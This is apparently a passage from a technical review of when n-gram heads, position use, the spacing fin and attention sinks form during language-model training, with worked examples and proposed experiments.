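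The experiment would need one ordinary run, three capped runs and three controls for each of five seeds, or 35 runs in total. Hoogland and colleagues report 6 GPU-hours per model. At that rate, the runs would take about 210 GPU-hours, less than the roughly 250 that Fittschen and colleagues used for their study. Repeating the experiment in a rotary model would take more compute. It would also require tracking the constant from the first MLP, since a delay in that signal could delay the previous-token heads.

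## Do n-gram heads appear abruptly in models trained on natural text?

The clearest sudden changes linked to n-gram heads so far come from artificial tasks. In natural text, researchers have seen models learn n-grams early in training, but more slowly, and nobody has shown that a particular head was responsible.

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens (one in a unigram, two in a bigram, three in a trigram). Researchers use the name "n-gram head" for two different mechanisms. One stores sequences that were common in the training text, which helps the model predict "Press" after "Associated". The other, an in-context n-gram head, searches the current text for earlier matches. If a passage contains the invented phrase "zorb quil mep", this head can predict "mep" when "zorb quil" appears again. An induction head is the simplest in-context n-gram head because it matches only one token.

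Memory and copying can produce the same prediction. When "Associated Press" appears twice in an article, a model could predict the second "Press" from memory, by copying the earlier mention, or both. Researchers can rule out memory by testing the model on random tokens, and can rule out copying by testing it on a phrase's first appearance in a text.

### Stored n-grams

Hoogland and colleagues matched the first two stages of their two-layer model to stored n-grams. For stage LM1, they counted how often each token follows each other token in the training text, then compared those frequencies, q, with the model's predictions, p:

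bigram score = −Σ q(next | current) · log p(next | current)

The score takes its lowest possible value when the model's predictions equal the frequencies. The model's lowest score, reached near step 900, was only 0.3 nats above that value.

A falling bigram score can be misleading, because a model also gets closer to the bigram frequencies just by learning which tokens are common. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that models first approached the unigram frequencies, then the bigram frequencies, and later moved away from both as their predictions became more refined. The unigram and bigram frequencies in that study were 3.86 bits apart on average. Hoogland and colleagues used different text and tokens, but the remaining gap between their model and the bigram frequencies, 0.3 nats (about 0.4 bits), is far too small for a model that had learned only unigrams.

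LM1 takes up less than 2% of the run, but it is hard to call it a jump because it starts at step 0, when loss usually falls fastest and there is no earlier flat period for comparison. Bigram prediction also needs no attention head, since the residual stream can carry the current token's encoding directly to the output layer, which converts it into a prediction.

For stage LM2, Hoogland and colleagues collected 1,000 common n-grams of each length. They took these from the vocabulary of GPT-2, which consists of frequent pieces of text, and split each piece into their own model's smaller tokens. The n-gram score is

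n-gram score = (loss at position n of ordinary text) / (loss on the last token of the common n-grams)

The score rises when the model improves more on the common sequences than on ordinary text. It rose a lot during LM2 for sequences of three and four tokens. In a sample passage, the gains included the later fragments of "L/in/ux" and "P/y/th/on", so the model was partly learning to finish words.

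LM2 runs from step 900 to step 6,500, a span covering 11% of training. Its boundaries, like those of the later stages, are based on the local learning coefficient, so they do not show that the n-gram score rose abruptly. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithmic time axis and how flat a curve must be to count as a plateau.

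### The heads that store common phrases

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, looked inside the same type of model. They adapted the coefficient to measure a single head by holding all the other weights fixed:

λ = −lim log₂ [vol(t/2) / vol(t)], as t goes to zero

Here vol(t) is the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights that keep the loss within t of its current value. If halving t cuts the volume to an eighth, λ is 3. A higher λ means the head's weights have to be specified more precisely, roughly as one would expect if the head had memorised many separate facts. Researchers can also measure the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code, to see what the head specialises in.

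To find out what each head did, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose the most. They used "multigram" for a common sequence that may have gaps, such as "prevent … from".

| Type of head at the end of training | Number | What the heads help with |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Repeated sequences, especially names and dates |
| Current-token | 1 | Not tied to one kind of phrase |
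| Induction | 2 | Repeated sequences, with one head leaning towards code |
| Multigram, first layer | 5 | Prepositional phrases, words after a quotation, brackets |
| Multigram, second layer | 6 | "First-ever", "neither … nor", closing brackets |

Most of the heads are therefore multigram heads, although this type is partly defined as heads that did not fit the other types. Heads of the same type also had similar coefficient curves over training, and a clustering algorithm given only these curves recovered the types. Second-layer heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more multigrams.

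The curves started out similar and gradually diverged. Many heads also changed function. At step 8,500, several of the heads that later became previous-token, current-token or induction heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams. The two induction heads formed several thousand steps apart.

Wang and colleagues also found signs that the first-layer multigram heads had begun to support those in the second layer. They removed the first-layer multigram heads' contribution to just one second-layer head, which specialises in closing brackets. This made the head's predictions for nested brackets worse, but only from about the point in training when other measures suggested that the heads had begun to work together. By the end of training, the effect on brackets that were not nested was small. This is good evidence of a circuit and shows roughly when it began to matter.

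It does not show which heads caused the improvement in LM2. Some attention head must have been involved, because predicting the end of a longer n-gram requires information from earlier tokens. But the detailed head classifications come from step 8,500, after LM2 had ended, and from the end of training. Wang and colleagues report that ablations suggest the first-layer multigram heads mainly predict multigrams throughout training, which makes them the obvious candidates. To test this, researchers could remove these heads at checkpoints within LM2, measure the n-gram score each time, and compare the effect with that of removing other heads. They would then have to suppress the heads during training to see whether this delays or prevents the improvement.

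The eleven heads store many different phrases, so the improvement may have no single cause. A head could learn "first-ever" at one point in training and "year-ago" at another, and the average could rise smoothly even if the head learned each phrase suddenly.

### An early statistical phase in Pythia

Larger models also learn simple statistics first. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) looks for a single direction inside a model that encodes how common each token is. In Pythia, this direction is absent from the untrained weights and almost fully formed within a few thousand training steps.

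In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed many such directions at once. They used a crosscoder, a small network trained to represent the activity in one layer as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. All checkpoints share the dictionary, but each feature has a separate direction and strength at each checkpoint. A feature's strength is near zero at checkpoints before it forms, so the strengths show when each feature forms.

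Ge and colleagues applied this method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Features also changed direction sharply around then, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the end of a statistical learning phase and the start of a feature learning phase.

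The first strong induction head in Pythia 1B appears around step 1,000, where Pythia has few public checkpoints. These checkpoints therefore cannot show whether the statistical phase ended before induction heads formed, or whether one change helped cause the other.

Ge and colleagues also measured how long each feature took to grow from its first appearance to its peak. Some formed abruptly and others gradually. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and features that respond to repeated sequences appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The repeated-sequence features appeared much later than induction heads form in Pythia 1B, but the models differ in size, and features are different from heads. One induction head can serve many kinds of repeated token, and the features that describe its effects may keep forming long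 after the head does.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints. Early features included one for the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans", while later ones covered whole groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs. The checkpoints are billions of tokens apart, so comparing them shows what changed but not how quickly. Neither crosscoder study traces the early statistics to an attention head.

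### Sudden drops on Markov chains

Jumps in in-context n-gram matching are much clearer in models trained on artificial sequences. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current symbol. Each sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the model had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence itself.

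Suppose the symbols so far are 1 2 1 2 1 2 1. A model that only counts symbols finds four 1s and three 2s, so it slightly favours 1 as the next symbol. A model that counts what followed each earlier 1 finds a 2 all three times. If it adds one imaginary count for each symbol, it gives 2 a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. The added counts keep it from being certain on so little evidence.

The two-layer transformers at first treated all symbols as equally likely. Their loss fell quickly as they learned to count single symbols in the sequence, stayed nearly flat for a long time, then dropped again as they learned to count pairs. By the end, their attention patterns matched the standard induction circuit. The loss of one-layer models never dropped a second time.

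The pattern continued when each symbol depended on the previous two. A model with three heads per layer went through four stages: it treated all symbols as equally likely, then counted single symbols, then pairs, and finally triples. The loss stayed flat for long periods between drops. Models with only one head per layer did no better than counting pairs.

Edelman and colleagues also changed the training data to find the cause of the delay. When single-symbol counts carried no useful information, the model learned to count pairs much sooner and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The simpler strategy had apparently delayed learning of the better one. Their analysis of a simplified model suggests that this happens because training at first pushes the first layer mainly towards the current symbol, which supports simple counting, and pushes it towards the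 previous symbol only after the second layer has started to match symbols.

The same analysis predicted that the first layer would also come to favour positions three and five steps back, although only the position one step back is useful. Edelman and colleagues saw this alternating pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop. This makes the explanation more convincing, since few other accounts would predict the pattern.

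### Built-in n-gram heads

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a harder task in *In-Context Language Learning*. They generated random artificial languages, each with its own rules for which symbols could follow which, and gave the model 10 to 20 example strings from a language it had not seen before. In an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token, so together they could carry information from two tokens back. The head in layer 5 then attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the two most recent tokens.

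The models' predictions fit this account. Akyürek and colleagues compared predictions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for completely different ones. A 12-layer transformer was closer to a rule that matches the last two tokens (0.21) than to the true probabilities of the language (0.36). A two-layer transformer was closer to the rule that matches only one token. But Akyürek and colleagues studied the models after training and did not remove the heads, so these results do not show when the heads formed or how much the predictions depended on them.

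They did test whether such heads help with natural text, by building fixed matching heads into models with 340 million parameters and training the models on 7 billion tokens. Each head attended equally to every place where the last one, two or three tokens had occurred before, and the model learned only how to use the information from those places. RetNet and GLA, the other two models in the table, use a running summary of earlier text instead of ordinary attention. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better.

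| Model | No built-in heads | One-token matches only | Matches of one, two and three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | not reported | 15.82 |
| RetNet | 16.55 | not reported | 15.86 |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.54 | 15.24 |

The transformer improved the most, by 6.7%, even though it could in principle have learned n-gram heads itself. Either it had not learned them well from 7 billion tokens, or having them from the start let it learn other things instead.

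The comparison within GLA is the most useful here because it isolates the benefit of longer matches. Adding them lowered perplexity from 15.54 to 15.24, a reduction in loss of only about 0.02 nats per token. If a similar model learned longer matches suddenly, its average loss would change very little, and a method that looks for bumps in the loss curve could easily miss it.

Building n-gram heads into a model is also a training-time intervention, like the smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues. Akyürek and colleagues report only the final perplexity, but checkpoints from the same runs could show whether the built-in heads removed a jump that the ordinary models go through.

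### Exact and partial matches

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that an n-gram head can give some weight to partial matches as well as full ones.

Their circuit matches the last k tokens. In the first layer, k copying heads each look back a fixed distance, one head for the token one step back, another for the token two steps back, and so on. Each position then holds a record of the tokens just before it. In the second layer, one head compares the last k tokens of the text with the record at every earlier position. Each agreement adds a match weight, β, to that position's score, and the head's attention is proportional to e raised to the score. The prediction for a token m is the share of attention that goes to places where m occurred:

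P(m) = [e^κ/V + Σ e^(score) for positions that hold m] / [e^κ + Σ e^(score) for all positions]

V is the vocabulary size. The terms with κ apply only if the text begins with a special start token. That token receives a fixed amount of attention, which the model spreads evenly over the vocabulary.

Take k = 2, set both match weights to 2, and leave out the start token. Suppose the text ends in P Q, and that six earlier positions count:

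- one place where P Q came before, followed by B
- two places where only one of the two tokens matched, both followed by C
- three places where neither matched, all followed by A

| Next token | Places | Weight of each | Total weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | e⁴ = 54.6 | 54.6 | 0.75 |
| C | 2 | e² = 7.4 | 14.8 | 0.20 |
| A | 3 | e⁰ = 1 | 3.0 | 0.04 |

The model gives B clearly the highest probability but still gives some to C and A, which is sensible when a full match has occurred only once. If we add a start token with κ = 4 and the vocabulary has five tokens, B's probability falls to 0.52, because the start token receives as much attention as a full match.

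The match weights determine how far the circuit relies on full matches. This table uses the same six positions, with both weights changing together.

| Match weight | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

When the weights are zero, the circuit counts single tokens, and when they are high, it uses almost only full matches. A model could therefore move from one strategy to the other as the two weights increase smoothly, without a new head appearing.

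D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on chains with five symbols in which each symbol depended on the previous two. The models, including a standard transformer with an MLP, learned the predicted attention patterns. When different pairs of symbols had unrelated continuations, models with a start token attended to full matches and to the start token. When pairs that shared their latest symbol had similar continuations, the models also gave weight to partial matches, with the latest symbol counting more than the older one. In that setting, a hand-built circuit with only two trainable numbers did as well as the fully trained models.

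These results come from finished models, so they do not show whether the match weights grew slowly or jumped during training. They are also based on attention patterns and predictions rather than on removing heads.

### Why the drops may not carry over to natural text

In the Markov-chain tasks, one context length is best for every prediction, so once the model can match that length, its loss falls on all predictions at once. In natural text, many lengths are useful. Matching one token may be enough to complete a rare name, while a quotation may need three or four to distinguish it from similar phrases. The model also predicts many common sequences from stored n-grams, without any matching.

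Averaging over many patterns can hide sudden changes in each of them. Suppose a model learns 1,000 patterns, taking 100 steps for each, and the starting points are spread evenly over 50,000 steps. It then learns about two patterns every 100 steps, so the average loss falls in nearly a straight line. The plateau on Markov chains also depended on the data, since it disappeared when Edelman and colleagues made single-symbol counts useless.

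Still, the same doubts could once have applied to induction heads, which do form abruptly in models trained on natural text. Longer matching might also develop abruptly, because it needs at least two new parts. The model has to bring in information from two tokens back, and the matching head has to use it. Neither part helps much without the other, and this kind of dependence produced the sudden drop in the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues. But a model with induction heads already has a partial solution, so the remaining gain is small and training may make the change only slowly.

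Some evidence suggests that language models learn to use matches longer than one token. The replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper found a small contribution from two-token matches, but only in one trained model, so it doesn't show when during training the model learned to use them.

### A proposed test

The following experiment is a proposal, and none of the studies above carried it out. It would measure one-token and two-token matching separately at successive checkpoints. Each prompt would consist of random tokens and would contain these three sequences before ending in P Q:

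| Earlier sequence | What matches the ending P Q |
|---|---|
| P Q B | Both tokens |
| R Q C | Only the latest token |
| S T D | Neither token |

A model that matches only the latest token should favour B and C equally over D. A model that matches both should prefer B to C. In the circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues, without a start token, the comparison gives the match weights directly:

log P(C) − log P(D) = weight of the latest token

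log P(B) − log P(C) = weight of the older token

With both weights at 2, B would be about 7.4 times as likely as C. Other components also affect a full language model's predictions, so in such a model the two differences would only be indicators of matching. Researchers would need to vary the order of the three sequences, because models may favour recent text. They would also need to swap the roles of B, C and D, because some tokens are more likely than others to begin with.

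Dahiya and Blondin's dense rerun of Pythia would be a good place to start. The C–D difference should rise when induction heads form. If the B–C difference rose in the same interval, longer matching would probably be part of the same transition. If it rose later, researchers could test whether a smooth curve or a sudden one better fits held-out checkpoints, then repeat the test on the PolyPythias seeds. A slow rise in the B–C difference over the rest of training would be evidence against a separate transition.

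To find the mechanism, researchers would remove groups of heads and see which removals shrink the B–C difference without changing the C–D difference. They should not look only for heads that attend two tokens back, as in D'Angelo and colleagues' circuit, because the model Akyürek and colleagues studied seems to have used two previous-token heads in sequence instead.

The last step would be to change the training signal by leaving out the loss on tokens that a two-token match predicts correctly and a one-token match gets wrong. A control run would leave out the loss on the same number of random tokens. If the tokens in the first set drive longer matching, leaving out their loss should keep the B–C difference near zero while the C–D difference still rises at the usual time.

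## When do models begin to use position, and when do attention sinks form?

A model cannot learn three-token phrases unless it can tell the order of the two previous tokens. The small language model in which researchers have measured this starts using position about 2% of the way through training, and that use then develops gradually. Attention sinks also depend on position, because a head has to identify the first token regardless of which token it is. Their cause is better understood than that of most candidates, because a change to the architecture largely prevents them. But sinks formed at very different times in the three larger models that Xu tracked, and the jump reported in one of those models may appear only because the measurements were widely spaced.

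### Position in a small model

Without position information, attention treats the text before the current token as little more than an unordered collection. The two-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues studied gets this information from a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions. To find when the model began using these vectors, Hoogland and colleagues set them all to zero at successive checkpoints and measured the loss at 13 positions, from the 1st token to the 1,000th. Removing the vectors had almost no effect on the loss at any of the 13 positions until about step 900, the boundary between stages LM1 and LM2. After that, the loss was higher without the vectors than with them.

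The timing makes sense, because the bigrams the model learns in LM1 don't depend on position, while the longer n-grams it learns in LM2 depend on order. The model may therefore start using position as part of learning n-grams, rather than in a separate transition.

Setting the position vectors to zero may exaggerate how much the model depends on them, because the model otherwise never receives a zero position vector. Giving every token the same ordinary position vector would be a less disruptive test. The measurements also come from a single run.

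Hoogland and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the vectors themselves. This method finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. As training went on, plots of the leading components settled into Lissajous curves, the smooth figures made by combining waves of different frequencies.

Smooth curves alone are weak evidence of organisation, because a random walk produces them too. In a long random walk through many dimensions, the variance of the kth component is proportional to 1/k², so the first component accounts for

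1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 6/π² ≈ 61%

of the total. Points along a straight line would give 100%. In the model, the figure reached 94.2% by step 6,400, so the position vectors lay close to a line, perhaps a slightly curved one. Hoogland and colleagues point out that this arrangement would make it easier for one head to attend to several recent tokens, which it must do to learn n-grams by itself.

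The pattern in the position vectors developed gradually over the six checkpoints shown, from step 0 to step 6,400. Position became useful at roughly step 900, and the pattern was still developing thousands of steps later. An experiment could hold the vectors at zero until, say, step 3,000. This would almost certainly delay n-gram learning, so the informative result would be how fast the model caught up. If it caught up within a few hundred steps, the rest of the machinery for n-grams must have developed without position.

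Models with rotary embeddings need a different test because they have no position vectors to remove. The rotation is part of the attention formula and is active from the first training step. Researchers could set every rotation angle to zero, but this would also change the scores in heads that match content, since every head was trained with the rotation in place.

A behavioural test that would work for both designs is to shuffle all the tokens before the current one and measure how much the loss rises. The loss would rise for a model that uses token order, but not for one that uses only the current token or the set of words present. The PolyPythias runs have many early checkpoints, so this test could show how much seeds differ in when they begin to use position, provided this happens before the gap in checkpoints after step 512.

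### The spacing fin

The same small model also seems to develop a structure for tracking runs of spaces and line breaks, which *Embryology of a Language Model* calls the spacing fin. Researchers found it through susceptibilities. To calculate a susceptibility, they sample many weight settings near the trained ones and measure

χ = −Cov(A, B)

A is the rise in average loss when only one head's weights change. B is the loss on a particular token, minus the average loss. If the changes that harm the model overall also make this token especially hard to predict, χ is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive χ suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

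The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context gets a list of 16 numbers. The researchers calculated these lists for 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text and mapped them with UMAP, which tries to keep similar items close together. About 42,000 were spacing tokens, which consist only of spaces, line breaks, tabs and similar characters. Some of these formed a fin that stuck out from the rest. The tokens in the fin followed other spacing tokens, and those further out tended to follow longer runs of them, up to 665 tokens.

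These runs are common partly because the model's tokeniser has only 5,000 tokens and often treats each space as a separate token, so indented code contains long stretches of space tokens. A spacing fin might not be useful in a model with a different tokeniser.

The susceptibilities of spacing tokens began to fall at around step 1,000, shortly after the model began to use position. In the main run, the maps show no separate cluster of spacing tokens at step 900 but show one at step 9,000. By step 17,500 the cluster had joined the main body at one end, and by the end of training it had joined at both ends. From the four maps shown, we can date the separation only to within 8,100 steps, or 16% of the run. Hoogland and colleagues saved this type of model every 10 steps, so more maps could narrow that range considerably.

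All four seeds developed a fin, but not in the same way. The second seed also had a cluster that separated from the main body, while the third and fourth did not. The researchers had not studied these seeds as closely and do not know why they differed. The fin therefore replicates better than the way it develops during training, which is all that a method for finding stages could detect.

The fin also accounts for little of the overall variation. The first three principal components of the susceptibilities cover 98.4% of the variance, and the fin does not appear in a plot of them. The researchers did check that the fin was not an accident of one UMAP setting. They redrew the map with many settings and ignored anything that did not appear in all of them.

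The susceptibilities change steadily with the length of a run of spacing tokens. *Embryology of a Language Model* suggests that the model is counting these tokens, but the same trend could occur without counting. A head that spreads its attention over recent tokens would respond more strongly as more of them became spaces. Long runs of spaces may also be easier to predict, possibly because some heads copy repeated text.

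Code can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the earlier lines of a program are indented by four or eight spaces. A model that counts should give a word a higher probability after exactly four or eight spaces than after five. A model that only detects a long run of spaces should show no peaks at four and eight.

Causal evidence is also missing. Nobody has removed a group of heads and shown that the model then loses track of spaces, and the researchers say they cannot fully explain how the structure works. Wang and Murfet shrank the fin by changing the training data, but they measured that result with susceptibilities too. Until someone links the fin to a behaviour, it is a candidate for a new structure rather than for a transition that can be dated.

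### Why a head attends to the first token

An attention head's weights must add up to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no earlier token is useful. One solution is to put most of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, so that the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Suppose a head can attend to 100 positions and scores them all equally, so that each gets 1% of its attention. If the first token's score then rises by 7, its weight becomes

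e⁷ / (e⁷ + 99) ≈ 0.92

The other 99 tokens now share only 8% of the attention. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about a twelfth of what it was.

The first token is a convenient attention sink because every later token can attend to it. Rotary embeddings encode only the distance between tokens, so they do not mark which token is first. But the first token can attend only to itself, which makes the output of the first layer's heads distinctive at that position, so later layers can detect the first token.

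Xu found no sink heads in the first two layers of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B or OLMoE at any checkpoint measured, and none in Pythia's first four. The rotary embeddings that all three models use may partly explain this. In the first layer, a token at the start of the text has the same key, before rotation, as the same token anywhere else, so a head has no general way to single out the start unless the text begins with a special token. The second layer could in principle single out the start, so its lack of sinks needs another explanation. Xu suggests that sinks become useful only after several layers have mixed information between tokens.

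Sinks usually occur together with massive activations, which are a few numbers in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest, often at the first token. Models normalise the stream before each attention layer by dividing it by its typical size. If a stream contains 2,048 numbers of size 1 and one of them grows to 300, the typical size rises to about 6.7, so normalisation reduces the large number to about 45 and the others to about 0.15. The key a head computes from this stream then hardly depends on which token is there, so it can serve as the same target in every text.

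On this account, massive activations help to create sinks. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, describe another 2026 account, by Chen and Yao, in which the influence runs the other way. During training, each later token that attends to the first token sends a correction, or gradient, back to the first token's value vector. The total is

gradient at the first token = Σ aₜ · δₜ

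where aₜ is the attention that token t gives to the first token, and δₜ is the gradient at token t's attention output. If 500 tokens each give the first token 40% of their attention, and each δₜ has size 1, the total is 200 when the corrections all point the same way and about 9 when they are unrelated. Chen and Yao suggest that massive activations may develop in response to this pressure. Normalisation divides gradients by the size of the stream, so a larger stream receives smaller corrections.

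*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) gives reason to doubt that attention sinks always require massive activations, or vice versa. According to Kim and colleagues, it found that the two often occur together but differ in geometry and function. They also list it among several papers in which changes to normalisation or attention biases shift, suppress or separate the two.

Attention sinks, large first-token gradients and massive activations (an unusually large residual stream at the first token) all emerged together in the ordinary model that Kim and colleagues trained, so timing has not shown whether sinks need massive activations or the reverse. Researchers could test this by forking a run from a checkpoint before sinks form and limiting the size of the first token's residual stream. If sinks still formed, they would not need massive activations. Limiting attention to the first token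 instead would test whether massive activations need sinks.

### How sinks grew in three larger models

Xu counted a head as a sink head if its attention to the first token was at least 30 times an even share, and if this ratio was higher than the head's ratio for any of five other attention patterns. The table gives the percentage of all heads that qualified. The Pythia figure at 21 billion tokens comes from adding up the counts for each layer.

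| Tokens (billions) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | – | – |
| 6 | 10.9% | – | – |
| 20–23 | 29.7% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 52 | – | 0% | – |
| 80 | 46.1% | – | – |
| 104–117 | – | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264 | – | 70.3% | – |
| 419 | – | – | 50.8% |
| 1,350–1,677 | – | 80.9% | 71.5% |
| End of training | 57.8% | 80.9% | 75.8% |

Xu describes the growth in Pythia and OLMoE as gradual, and the rise from 7.4% to 70.3% in OLMo as a sharp phase transition. The OLMo rise is the largest between any two neighbouring rows, but it took place over 147 billion tokens, and its average rate was not unusual.

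| Model and interval (billions of tokens) | Rise, in percentage points | Per billion tokens | Per 1,000 steps | Per doubling of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 to 6 | 10.9 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Pythia, 6 to 21 | 18.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 11 |
| OLMoE, 20 to 104 | 38.7 | 0.46 | 1.9 | 17 |
| OLMo, 117 to 264 | 62.9 | 0.43 | 0.9 | 54 |

Per token, OLMo's sinks spread about as fast as OLMoE's and more slowly than Pythia's did early in training. Per step, they spread more slowly than in either of the other two. The rise looks exceptional only on a logarithmic scale. It could still have been abrupt if most of it happened in a small part of the interval between the two measurements, but two measurements can't show whether it did.

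OLMo does stand out for how late the growth began. According to Xu's tables, OLMo had no sink heads at 52 billion tokens, when Pythia must already have had sinks in at least 30% of its heads. However, the paper's text contradicts the tables by placing OLMo's first sink at 10 billion tokens.

The 30-times threshold, which is about 12% of a head's attention in these tests, could also make a smooth change look sudden. If every head in a model slowly raised its attention to the first token from 10% to 15%, the share of sink heads would jump from 0% to 100%. The heads' average attention to the first token would be a better measure because it would show a small, steady increase.

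#### The missing checkpoints

The claim of a discontinuous jump rests on Xu's description of the checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens (steps 56,000 and 126,000) as "adjacent published checkpoints". In its *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), Ai2 promises a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps, which would put 69 more between them. The card marks this release as "coming soon", so it does not prove that the files are available. But Xu describes the checkpoints in the study as selected, and they include steps 1,000, 5,000, 11,000 and 56,000, which fit a regular spacing of 1,000 steps and no wider one.

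The jump therefore probably comes from a gap in the measurements rather than in the released checkpoints. If the 69 checkpoints are available and the share of sink heads only rises, a binary search measuring seven of them would be enough to find where the share passes 40%, to within 1,000 steps. Measuring about ten evenly spaced checkpoints would show the shape of the rise, which matters more here.

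#### Different training texts

Xu also says that OLMo and OLMoE trained on the same text, a filtered web collection called DCLM. Since OLMoE's growth looked smoother, Xu concludes that its mixture-of-experts design, which uses many MLPs, smooths sink formation. But the developers describe training mixtures that overlap without being the same. Ai2 trained OLMo 1B July 2024 on version 1.7 of Dolma. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoE* that they combined web text from DCLM with code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia, some of which also appears in Dolma 1.7.

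The comparison therefore changes the text, the architecture and the batch size together. Each step covers about twice as many tokens in OLMoE. Xu's comparison of Pythia with OLMo was meant to isolate the effect of the text, but it has a similar problem. Although both models are dense (every token uses all the weights), OLMo has twice as many heads and trains on longer passages. None of these differences alone can explain the curves.

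Two models trained by Muennighoff and colleagues may allow a fairer comparison. One is a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for each token. Both were trained on 130 billion tokens with the same configuration, apart from changes needed for the experts. If the checkpoints still exist, measuring sinks in them would test Xu's explanation directly. OLMoE had sinks in 42% of its heads by 104 billion tokens, so the runs are long enough to reveal a large difference.

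#### Sinks and induction heads

Xu's main conclusion is that sinks form separately from induction heads, and 10 to 20 times later in OLMo and OLMoE. The size of this gap depends on comparing unequal milestones, since Xu dated induction to when three heads qualified and sinks to when half of all heads did (128 heads in OLMo).

The order in which induction heads and sinks first appear is less clear. OLMoE already had both at its first public checkpoint. In Pythia, sinks first appear between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and the first strong induction head forms near the start of the same interval. Only OLMo shows a clear order, with an induction head by 10 billion tokens and sinks after 52 billion. If its tables are right, this one run shows that induction heads can form long before sinks become common.

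Another difference from induction heads is that heads that became sinks stayed sinks, in all three models and at every threshold Xu tested. The date given for the spread of sinks is therefore less likely to change with the choice of heads, though it still depends on how many heads a researcher requires to be sinks before counting them as widespread.

### Gates that prevent sinks

If heads use the first token as a way to add nothing, then giving them another way to add nothing should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu and colleagues tested a design that does this in 2025. As Kim and colleagues describe it, each head's output passes through a gate:

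gated output = σ(x·W) ⊙ output

Here x is the current token's residual stream, W is a learned set of weights, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching numbers. A gate near zero can now suppress a head's output. In Qiu and colleagues' most effective version, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Training also became more stable, and Qwen3-Next, a large commercial-scale model, uses the design.

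Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison by training models with the Pythia 410M architecture, with and without gates. During training, attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and later layers of the ordinary model but stayed low throughout in the gated model. The table shows the final checkpoints.

| Measure | Ordinary | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | 0.084 | 0.013 |
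| First token's value gradient, relative to other tokens | 25.4 | 5.7 |
| Size of massive activations | 320 | 67 |

A model that spread its attention evenly would still give the first token more attention than later tokens, because early tokens have few others to attend to. In texts of 512 tokens, the length Kim and colleagues used to test another model, the first token's average share would be about 0.013. If they used the same length here, the gated model has no sink left on average.

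This does not seem to make the gated model worse. Kim and colleagues trained simple predictors on the contents of each layer, and these predicted the next token about equally well in both models. Sinks therefore seem to be one solution to a problem that the architecture creates, and a model that has another solution can do without them. Other designs, such as Softpick, try to remove the problem by changing the function that forces attention weights to add up to one.

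#### What the gate changes

Qiu and colleagues attributed the effect to sparsity, meaning that the gate filters out context that is irrelevant to the current token. Kim and colleagues offer a more specific account based on what a sink does to a head's outputs. When most tokens attend to the same first token, their outputs all contain the same component. They model the outputs at n positions, with d numbers each, as

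Y = √d · a · s·uᵀ + σZ

The shared component has strength a. The list s gives its share at each position, and u is the direction it points in. The rest, σZ, is random noise of size σ. In a large matrix of this kind, the shared component stands out from the noise only if

a² > σ² · √(n/d)

With 512 positions, 2,048 numbers per position and σ = 1, the threshold for a² is 0.5. If a² is 2 and a gate keeps a fifth of the component's energy, a² falls to 0.4, which is below the threshold, and the component can no longer be distinguished from the noise. Kim and colleagues treat this as an idealised guide because a real gate also changes the noise.

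The threshold can also make a sink seem to form later and more suddenly than it did. If a sink strengthens steadily during training, so that a² rises from 0.3 to 0.7, a researcher looking for a component that stands out would find none until a² passed 0.5.

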